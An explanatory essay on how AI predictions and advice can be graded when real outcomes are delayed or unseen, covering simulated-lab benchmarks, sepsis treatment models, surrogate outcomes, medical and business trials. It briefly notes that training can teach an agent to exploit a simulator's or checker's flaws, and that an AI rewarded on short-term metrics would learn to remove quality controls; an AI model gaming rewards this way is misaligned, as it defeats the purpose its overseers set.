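Duan and colleagues tested six models on 137 of the simpler systems. The first score in the table is the relative error in concentrations predicted from the submitted reactions. The other two are F1 scores, which combine the share of submitted reactions that are correct with the share of true reactions found. A perfect F1 score is 1. To count as correct in the last column, a reaction must also have the right modifiers, which are molecules such as enzymes that change a reaction's speed without being used up.

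| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Reactions found | Reactions found, with modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All six models did better with experiments than without them, so they learned something from the results. But they found few of the reactions, and their error was larger on more complex systems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, it rose from about 0.1 on systems with two reactions to 0.55 on systems with ten. The error also grew when Duan and colleagues changed the starting concentrations, which suggests that the models had partly fitted their equations to the experiments they had run.

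These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but a newer test found a similar weakness. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes simulated worlds whose physical laws differ from our own, so a model can't just recall them. The strongest of 11 models succeeded in only about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. The model that predicted movements most accurately did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra experiments. Someone who wants to know what will happen under new conditions also needs a correct explanation.

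Skill in a simulator may not carry over to a real laboratory. SciGym's measurements contain no noise, so one run of each experiment is enough. An agent trained there would have no reason to learn to repeat experiments, and in a laboratory it could mistake chance variation for an effect. SciGym also reports every molecule at many points in time, whereas a laboratory can often measure only a few. Developers could fix both problems by adding noise and hiding some of the measurements.

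Omissions from the equations are harder to fix. A real cell contains reactions that the simulator's designers simplified or didn't know about, and an agent can't learn to discover kinds of process that never occur in its training. Training can also teach an agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as it can with any faulty checker. Duan and colleagues expect the skills that SciGym measures to be useful on real data, but they did not test this.

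### Least reliable where the answer matters most

A model trained on published experiments learns from a sample in which successes are overrepresented. If 20 of 100 experiments succeed, and journals publish every success but only one in ten failures, the published record contains 20 successes and 8 failures. A model trained on that record would predict a success rate of 71%, although the true rate is 20%.

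A test built from published papers can't reveal this error, because its questions went through the same selection. BrainBench and *SciPredict* both have this problem. A laboratory's archive avoids it only if the archive includes failed experiments, and even then it reflects what researchers thought worth trying. Selection affects simulators less directly, through the findings that their designers built into the equations.

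A model's prediction is most trustworthy when many similar experiments already exist, but the result of another similar experiment is seldom worth much. An experiment is most valuable when its outcome is in doubt and would change what researchers do next. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon a study if a model's prediction contradicts the result they expect, even though the model may be wrong because of a gap or error in the literature. In that case, running the study could lead to a breakthrough.

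Prediction errors tend to be larger when a model is used to pick the best candidate from many. Suppose a chemist uses a model to rank 1,000 molecules whose true scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation. The top prediction will be about 96, but that molecule's true score will average only about 73, because a molecule is more likely to rank first if the model overrates it. The top molecule is still much better than a random one, so the model is useful for deciding what to test, but the chemist would be badly misled if she took the predicted score as the result.

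Predictions can also make a real experiment cheaper without replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents an unreliable substitute for people and study how to combine the two. A simple version works like this:

*estimated effect = average predicted effect + average error of the predictions among real participants*

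The second term corrects the model's bias, including any tendency to predict effects twice their real size, provided the real participants are a random sample of the people under study. If the predictions reduce the unexplained variation in people's answers by a quarter, and producing more of them costs almost nothing, the experiment needs about a quarter fewer participants. Poor predictions reduce the number of participants needed by less, or not at all, but they don't bias the result.

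## How can medical decisions be graded before patients' outcomes are known?

Hospitals keep records of which treatments millions of patients received and how they fared, so trainers can grade answers to some medical questions as they would grade forecasts on questions that have already resolved. If a woman had a breast scan in 2021 and doctors diagnosed a cancer in 2023, a trainer can use that diagnosis to grade any model's reading of the scan. Treatment advice is harder to grade because the treatment changes the outcome, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment.

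### How a good drug can look harmful

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients, and from 10% to 8% among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severely ill patients but only 10 of 100 mildly ill ones. About 37 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 14 of the 100 untreated. A model trained on these totals would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, although it lowers the risk in both groups.

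Severity is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Comparing patients of equal severity removes the error, but only if the records include severity. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every confounder. For example, a doctor may have treated a patient more aggressively because the patient looked grey, but never written that down.

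Doctors' judgements can also distort tests of models that only make predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of commercial software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than a coin toss. Its earlier success may have come from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

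### Reweighting old decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule would perform from records of decisions made by another rule. Most methods give extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new rule recommends, so that these patients stand in for everyone else. The basic version, called importance sampling, uses two formulas:

*patient's weight = product, over all decisions, of (chance that the new rule makes the doctor's choice / chance that doctors make that choice for such a patient)*

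*estimated result of the new rule = average over all patients of (weight × outcome)*

Suppose doctors give a drug to 20% of patients with a certain condition, and the new rule would give it to all of them. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient gets a weight of zero. Out of 1,000 patients, the 200 who received the drug then represent all 1,000. If the records include every confounder, the estimate is right on average.

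The problem arises when treatment involves a series of decisions. The table is based on 10,000 patients, a rule that always recommends the same option, and doctors who choose that option half the time at each step.

| Decisions per patient | Records that match the rule throughout | Weight of each matching record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5 | About 313 | 32 |
| 10 | About 10 | 1,024 |
| 13 | About 1 | 8,192 |

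With ten decisions, the estimate depends entirely on about ten of the 10,000 patient records. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated death rate is 2 × 1,024 / 10,000, or about 20%. One more death would raise it to 31%.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained a model on intensive-care records of sepsis patients. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give these patients and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The model made a recommendation for every four hours of a patient's stay. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly what it recommended throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, at about 15 hours compared with the average of 52. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

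The basic estimates were very unstable and often fell far outside the range of possible results. Gottesman and colleagues also tried a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias. Under one such method, the rule that scored best was never to give anyone fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who match this rule are those whose doctors saw no need for either treatment, and they usually survive.

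Gottesman and colleagues recommend checking how many patients support an estimate, and evaluating only rules that stay close to what doctors already do. Rules that allow several options at each step also match more records. These precautions are sensible, but they make old records most useful for judging small changes in practice. The records provide almost no evidence about a treatment plan that no doctor has tried.

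### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, appeared later in 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one American hospital. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Simulated patients moved between states as often as real patients did in the records. The model gained 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

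Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model, chose the one that scored highest on a cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its recommendations scored 84.5 points under off-policy evaluation, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations also had the lowest death rate.

The estimate looks too good. Even if survival long after a decision counts in full, 84.5 points implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, but 16.4% of patients in the second group of hospitals died before discharge. For the estimate to be right, changing the doses of fluids and vasopressors would have to halve deaths from a condition whose treatment has been hard to improve for many years.

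In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that the rule of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the method barely tests a model on its hardest cases. If a very sick patient dies despite aggressive treatment, the death counts against the doctors but has little effect on the score of a model that would have treated the patient differently. They also built their own version using data from 5,366 patients, and it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

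Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single example. They agreed that the no-drug rule scores well only because the method compares it with the healthiest patients. But they denied that this explains their own result, since the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They had also restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors used reasonably often. In more than two-thirds of the 750 states, at least 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

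The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician had only learned to withhold treatment. It does not make the 84.5 points credible, because a method that can rank an obviously dangerous rule above the doctors is unreliable for grading any other rule. Even with the 5% limit, very few patients may have received the full sequence of recommended treatments. If doctors chose a recommended treatment 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 would match all three.

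The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three members of the AI Clinician team, had already plotted death rates this way for their own sepsis model. The same pattern appeared for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that gave no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so death rates will seem lowest when doctors follow almost any rule that recommends modest doses.

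Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to treat patients.

### Sepsis models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies covered more hospitals and narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their data covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Their model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick for the medical newsletter JournalFeed. When doctors had acted as the model recommended, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for other recorded differences between patients.

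Far more patient records match a single decision about when to start a drug than match a long series of doses, so this estimate is more reliable than the AI Clinician's. Confounding is still a concern. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, cites data in which patients who started vasopressin at higher doses of norepinephrine died more often, and attributes this to how ill they already were, not to the timing. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents the effect as fact, but the intensive-care doctor quoted in the article warns that the study does not show that the model decides better than doctors do.

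In 2026, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues reported a more basic problem, according to Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*. Many studies had slightly misaligned the times of measurements and treatments, so a model's input for a decision could include information from after that decision. Jeter and colleagues had described a similar risk in the AI Clinician's four-hour summaries. If, within the same four hours, a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, the summary may show normal blood pressure alongside the drug. A model could learn from this that patients with normal blood pressure need a vasopressor.

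This is a form of temporal leakage, and testing on other old records doesn't reveal it if they have the same misalignment. Tang said the misalignment affected most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment in the past decade, including some of his own. In simulations based on real patients, models trained on misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patients' states. Once Tang and colleagues had corrected the timing, reinforcement learning didn't change the death rate.

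Nobody has yet shown that a treatment rule learned this way saves lives. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis therapy, lists the lack of studies that follow patients forward in time as one of the main weaknesses of AI in the field.

### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

The AI Clinician's reward was based on whether patients were alive at 90 days. A trainer could get feedback within hours by rewarding normal blood pressure instead. Blood pressure would then be a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters.

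Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for being trained without a reward for improving blood pressure, because doctors give vasopressors to raise it. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had worsened survival in some trials. They also noted that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against treating patients just to make the numbers look good.

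A treatment can improve a surrogate, such as heart rhythm, and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Its main comparison included only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

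The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate would need to do to avoid such a mistake. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the real outcome. The hardest condition is that the surrogate must also capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome:

*chance of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = chance of the outcome, given the surrogate alone*

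If two patients have the same surrogate result, knowing which of them took the drug should not help a doctor predict who will live.

A surrogate can predict deaths well and still be a poor way to grade treatments, as an invented example shows. Among untreated patients, 10% have few irregular heartbeats and 90% have many. The death rate is 3% in the first group and 8% in the second, so 7.5% die overall. A new drug raises the share with few irregular beats to 80%. If the death rate within each group stayed the same, only 4% of treated patients would die. But if the drug also has a direct toxic effect that adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, 9% of treated patients die, compared with 7.5% of untreated patients. A model rewarded for suppressing irregular beats would still learn to prescribe the drug to everybody.

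Prentice's criterion doesn't remove the wait, because researchers can check it only in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the final outcome. A surrogate that works for one drug may then fail for another that acts on the body differently. This matters a great deal for training, since a model looking for better treatments will tend to choose ones that differ from those in past trials. (Businesses run into the same difficulty when they use early customer behaviour to predict long-term sales.)

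Early measurements can help a model learn which doses mattered, even if it is rewarded only for patients' survival. The AI Clinician received blood pressure as an input, but in four-hour summaries that hid rapid changes.

### Grading by physicians' criteria

A quicker approach is to ask doctors whether the advice is good. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, turns their judgement into a score that software can calculate. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to build it around 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. Another language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

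*points earned / highest possible number of points*

If a user describes crushing chest pain, for example, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance would score 10 out of 15, or 67%.

Grading a reply with a rubric can take seconds, which is fast enough for the grade to be used as a reward in training. A good reply can also score well even if the patient later has bad luck, so rubric grades are less noisy than outcomes. According to OpenAI, scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and o3. Average scores don't show some dangerous failures, however. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance fell by a third in the worst cases, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and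 at asking for missing information.

The physicians who wrote the rubrics can reward only what they believe is good care. In 1988, many physicians would have given points for prescribing a drug to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. A model trained on such a rubric would have learned to make the same mistake, and agreement between physicians would not have exposed it.

A good reply may also fail to change what the patient does. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people used AI chatbots to decide what to do about medical symptoms. They made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

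### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

A randomised trial avoids both confounding and the shortage of matching records. If a doctor's access to AI advice is assigned at random, the patients treated with and without it are alike on average. The trial also treats the whole course of care as the result of one decision, whether to provide the advice, so each option can be judged on about half of the patients.

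Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has tested such advice twice. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

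Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better, and published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days to check whether treatment had failed, for instance because symptoms had not cleared up or the patient had needed emergency care.

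Physicians again preferred the records of the officers with AI advice. The odds that they approved of the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the advice helped patients, though it may have helped a little.

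One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on a clinician's notes. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need about 150,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. It would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, with 33 in total.

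Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible defect, which a specialist confirmed. Even without the referral, the child might have seemed no worse two weeks later.

The tool may also have improved the records more than the care. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, and the physicians judged diagnoses and plans from those notes. If so, the physicians' ratings fail Prentice's condition, because the tool could raise them without affecting the patient. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. This fits the explanation, although some of these groups were small.

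Finally, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, although physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The trial measured the effect of offering the advice, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

The medical reference service epocrates suggests that future trials may have to measure the quality of care instead of patients' health, because measuring health outcomes requires so many patients. That would make trials faster and cheaper, but they would again depend on the kind of quality ratings that rose in Kenya while patients' outcomes barely changed.

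The trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released o3, with its doubled HealthBench score, and released GPT-5 a few weeks after the last patient joined. It updated GPT-5 several times before the results came out, by which time the trial's model was at least two generations old. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better, and describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

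### Two more years to count missed cancers

Breast cancer screening offers a longer comparison between early and late results. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with software called Transpara. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

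ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis found 44% fewer readings by radiologists, and that another found 29% more cancers detected. But detecting more cancers is not always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. If AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should appear in this period.

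Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases compared with 93. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial mainly tested whether the software was safe to use, which Gommers and colleagues had defined as no more than a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper end of the interval, 18%, was just within that limit.

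The trial also found that screening with the software caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The difference is statistically significant, but finding harmless cancers also raises this percentage. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share caught would still have risen to about 78%. There were fewer aggressive interval cancers with the software, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections were useful, but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

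The early and late results therefore point in the same direction, but the late result is far less certain because missed cancers are rare. Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer to count.

Nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the publication of the interval-cancer result. A trial of OpenAI's language models on the same schedule would have tested GPT-3 and reported after GPT-4 and GPT-5 had replaced it. Developers of mammography software can check a new version sooner by running it on stored images from women whose later diagnoses they know. This would show which cancers the new version flags, but not how radiologists would respond to its warnings or whether earlier treatment would help the women.

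## What can be learned from business decisions whose results arrive late?

Businesses can run far more trials than hospitals can, but only of some decisions. An online shop chooses prices and advertisements thousands of times a day, so it can treat similar customers differently and compare the results. The same shop may enter a foreign market once in ten years, which gives it a single result, years later, and nothing to compare it to.

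*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most are A/B tests, which show one version of a product to randomly chosen users and another to the rest. As in a medical trial, random assignment largely solves the problem of not knowing what would have happened otherwise. Delay remains a problem, because a typical test lasts three days to three months, while companies care about results over quarters or years.

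A decision that is rare for one company can be common across many. Thousands of companies have entered foreign markets, for example, and a trainer could collect their results. But these companies chose to enter, presumably because they expected to succeed, so their results are a poor guide to how the companies that stayed out would have done.

### A sale that has not happened yet

Advertisers want to know the chance that a click on an advertisement leads to a purchase, which they call a conversion. Customers may buy days or weeks after clicking. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) explains that the training data therefore label some clicks as failures only because the purchase has not happened yet.

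Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, after ten days on average. If the delays follow an exponential curve, 9.5% of clicks that are 30 days old will have produced a purchase, but only 3.9% of clicks that are five days old. A model trained on these records would predict less than half as many purchases per click for a new advertisement as for an equally effective old one. Waiting 30 days before using any click would remove most of the error, but the model would have no data from the past month.

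Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) offers a way to use recent clicks without treating them as failures. His model estimates two quantities together, the chance *p* that a click ever leads to a purchase and the rate *λ* at which the purchases arrive. Both can vary with the advertisement and the customer. For a click that has produced nothing so far,

*chance of no purchase after t days = (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)*

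The first term covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. Training adjusts *p* and *λ* to make the whole record of purchases and of clicks with no purchase yet as likely as possible. Old clicks are the best evidence about *p*, because few of the purchases they lead to are still to come. The timing of past purchases is evidence about *λ*.

In the example, a click that has not led to a purchase after five days still has a 6.3% chance of doing so. After 30 days, the chance is 0.6%. The model therefore learns much more from a long wait without a purchase than from a short one.

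Real delays may not follow an exponential curve, since some customers buy within minutes and others wait for payday. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates the shape of the curve from the data. Yasui and Fujita instead change the weight of each record. In the example, each purchase recorded among the five-day-old clicks would count as about 2.5 eventual purchases. They report that their method beat an existing one on past data and in live use. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much a customer will spend, which is harder because the total may still be unknown after the first purchase.

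These methods predict which clicks will precede a purchase, but not which purchases the advertisement caused. A customer who was going to buy anyway counts as a success. To measure the advertisement's effect, the company has to withhold it from some randomly chosen people, then wait to see what both groups buy.

### Estimating a nine-year effect from eighteen months of data

Companies shorten the wait for results by using surrogate outcomes, which are earlier measures that stand in for the final one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates in *The Surrogate Index* because a single one can easily miss part of a treatment's effect.

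Their method needs a new experiment, with early measurements only, and a set of older records that include the late outcome. The analyst uses the older records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements. She applies this model to everyone in the experiment, then compares the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the control group. In the simplest version, with two early measurements,

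*estimated long-run effect = b₁ × effect on measurement 1 + b₂ × effect on measurement 2*

where *b₁* and *b₂* come from the older records. Suppose a welcome email raises first-month visits by 0.5 per customer and first-month spending by $2. If each extra visit goes with $6 more spending over the year, and each extra dollar in the first month with $3 more, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 3 = $9 per customer.

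The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- chance decided who received the treatment, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics;
- the early measurements together capture the treatment's entire effect on the late outcome, which is Prentice's condition;
- people with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same late outcomes, on average, in the experiment and in the older records.

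Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with clickbait. If earlier advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. Adding time spent on the website would reduce the error, because visitors who feel tricked soon leave.

Hidden differences between customers can also bias the index. People with plenty of free time visit a website often, both this month and next year. A reminder email can produce an extra visit this month without giving anyone more free time, so that visit may not predict more visits next year. The experts at the workshop expected this kind of bias on their platforms. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with such hidden factors.

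Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to recover them with an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments.

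| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect estimated by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 36 | 6.4 points | 5.8 points |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which had a large effect at first, but the effect later faded. Anyone who assumed the effect after six quarters would last would have overestimated the average effect over nine years by more than 80%. The index's estimate was within 0.3 points of that average.

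This success depended partly on hindsight. With nine months of data the index was a third too low, and nobody could have known in 1990 that eighteen months would be enough. The second assumption fails Athey and colleagues' test with nine months of data and passes with eighteen, but the test requires the nine-year results. The other three places also ran their programmes at about the same time as Riverside, so an analyst eighteen months into the trial would have needed nine-year records from an older programme.

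The third assumption fails its test even with six quarters. People in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with similar early records. A constant gap like this shifts the predictions for both groups equally, so it cancels out when the analyst compares them, but a gap that depended on the early results would not. Without the second assumption, the data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so the method's apparent precision depends heavily on its assumptions.

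Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in past trials. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested such indices more broadly, on nine trials in poorer countries with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, partly because the early surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped. Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the estimates as a reasonable lower bound, though the estimate for any single programme could still be too high.

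*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing customers by the index also worked better than choosing them by early revenue, and the early-revenue rule did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. According to the paper, there was too little data to detect a modest difference between the index's rule and one learned from the final revenue.

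### When early results point the wrong way

Most experts at the workshop thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, in which the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. They also found that an elaborate index seldom improves much on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measurement the company cares about later.

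That helps trainers, but two months is short, and the workshop found little systematic evidence about longer periods. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are very bad or very good, so the tests that run long are not typical. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Early results reverse more often when a change affects the quality of what people see. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users with the old ranking. Facebook removed some quality controls, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. They were more active after one month but less active after two years. An AI system rewarded on the one-month results would have learned to remove those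 controls.

Optimising a surrogate may also weaken its correlation with the long-term outcome. In one expert's example, a company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need at least a few long experiments to check their surrogates, and that an index built from one kind of change may fail on another.

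### Ranking thirty new ventures

Decisions about which new venture to back are usually rare, and their results arrive late. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied a version whose results arrive within weeks. They asked roughly 20 language models and several groups of people to predict which of 30 American technology projects, all raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, would raise the most. The models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. The researchers registered the predictions before the outcomes were known.

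Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of pairs correctly, and its ranking correlated at 0.74 with the real one. The best of three investors with MBA training ordered 67% correctly, with a correlation of 0.45. A combined ranking from 346 managers ordered 56% correctly, only slightly better than guessing.

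The result is impressive, but the lead over people is uncertain. With only 30 outcomes, the difference between Gemini and the best investor is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063). The managers also had a harder task because each made only three comparisons. Their ranking therefore combined mostly single votes from hundreds of people with different standards, while each model applied its own judgement throughout. The best models did well again in a second sample of 26 projects, but no people took part.

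The managers did much better when judged by how much money their top five projects raised. Amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, and five projects raised about 88% of all the money. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the real top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five and between 83% and 89% for those of several models. An investor who can back only a few projects may care more about finding the largest ones than about the order of the other 25.

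The tournament measures fundraising, not business survival. A project can raise a lot of money and then fail to deliver its product, or deliver it and go bankrupt. Finished campaigns could supply trainers with thousands of resolved questions, but a model trained on them would learn what attracts backers. Teaching it which companies last would require waiting years for outcomes. Campaign results also don't show what a founder should have done differently, since each project ran only one campaign.

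### AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs

A randomised trial can test advice by its effect on profits. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 640 small-business owners in Kenya would have access to an assistant based on GPT-4, then followed the owners for five months. They found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit.

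The average seems to hide opposite effects. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose to follow.

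Business advice is hard to grade from its text alone. If a model suggests both a price cut and a new advertisement to two shop owners, the one with good judgement may pick the suggestion that suits her shop, while the other picks one that ruins his. A grader who read only the conversations would give the model the same mark for both. Profits would reflect the difference, but they also depend on the owner's choices and luck, so they are a noisy reward for the model.

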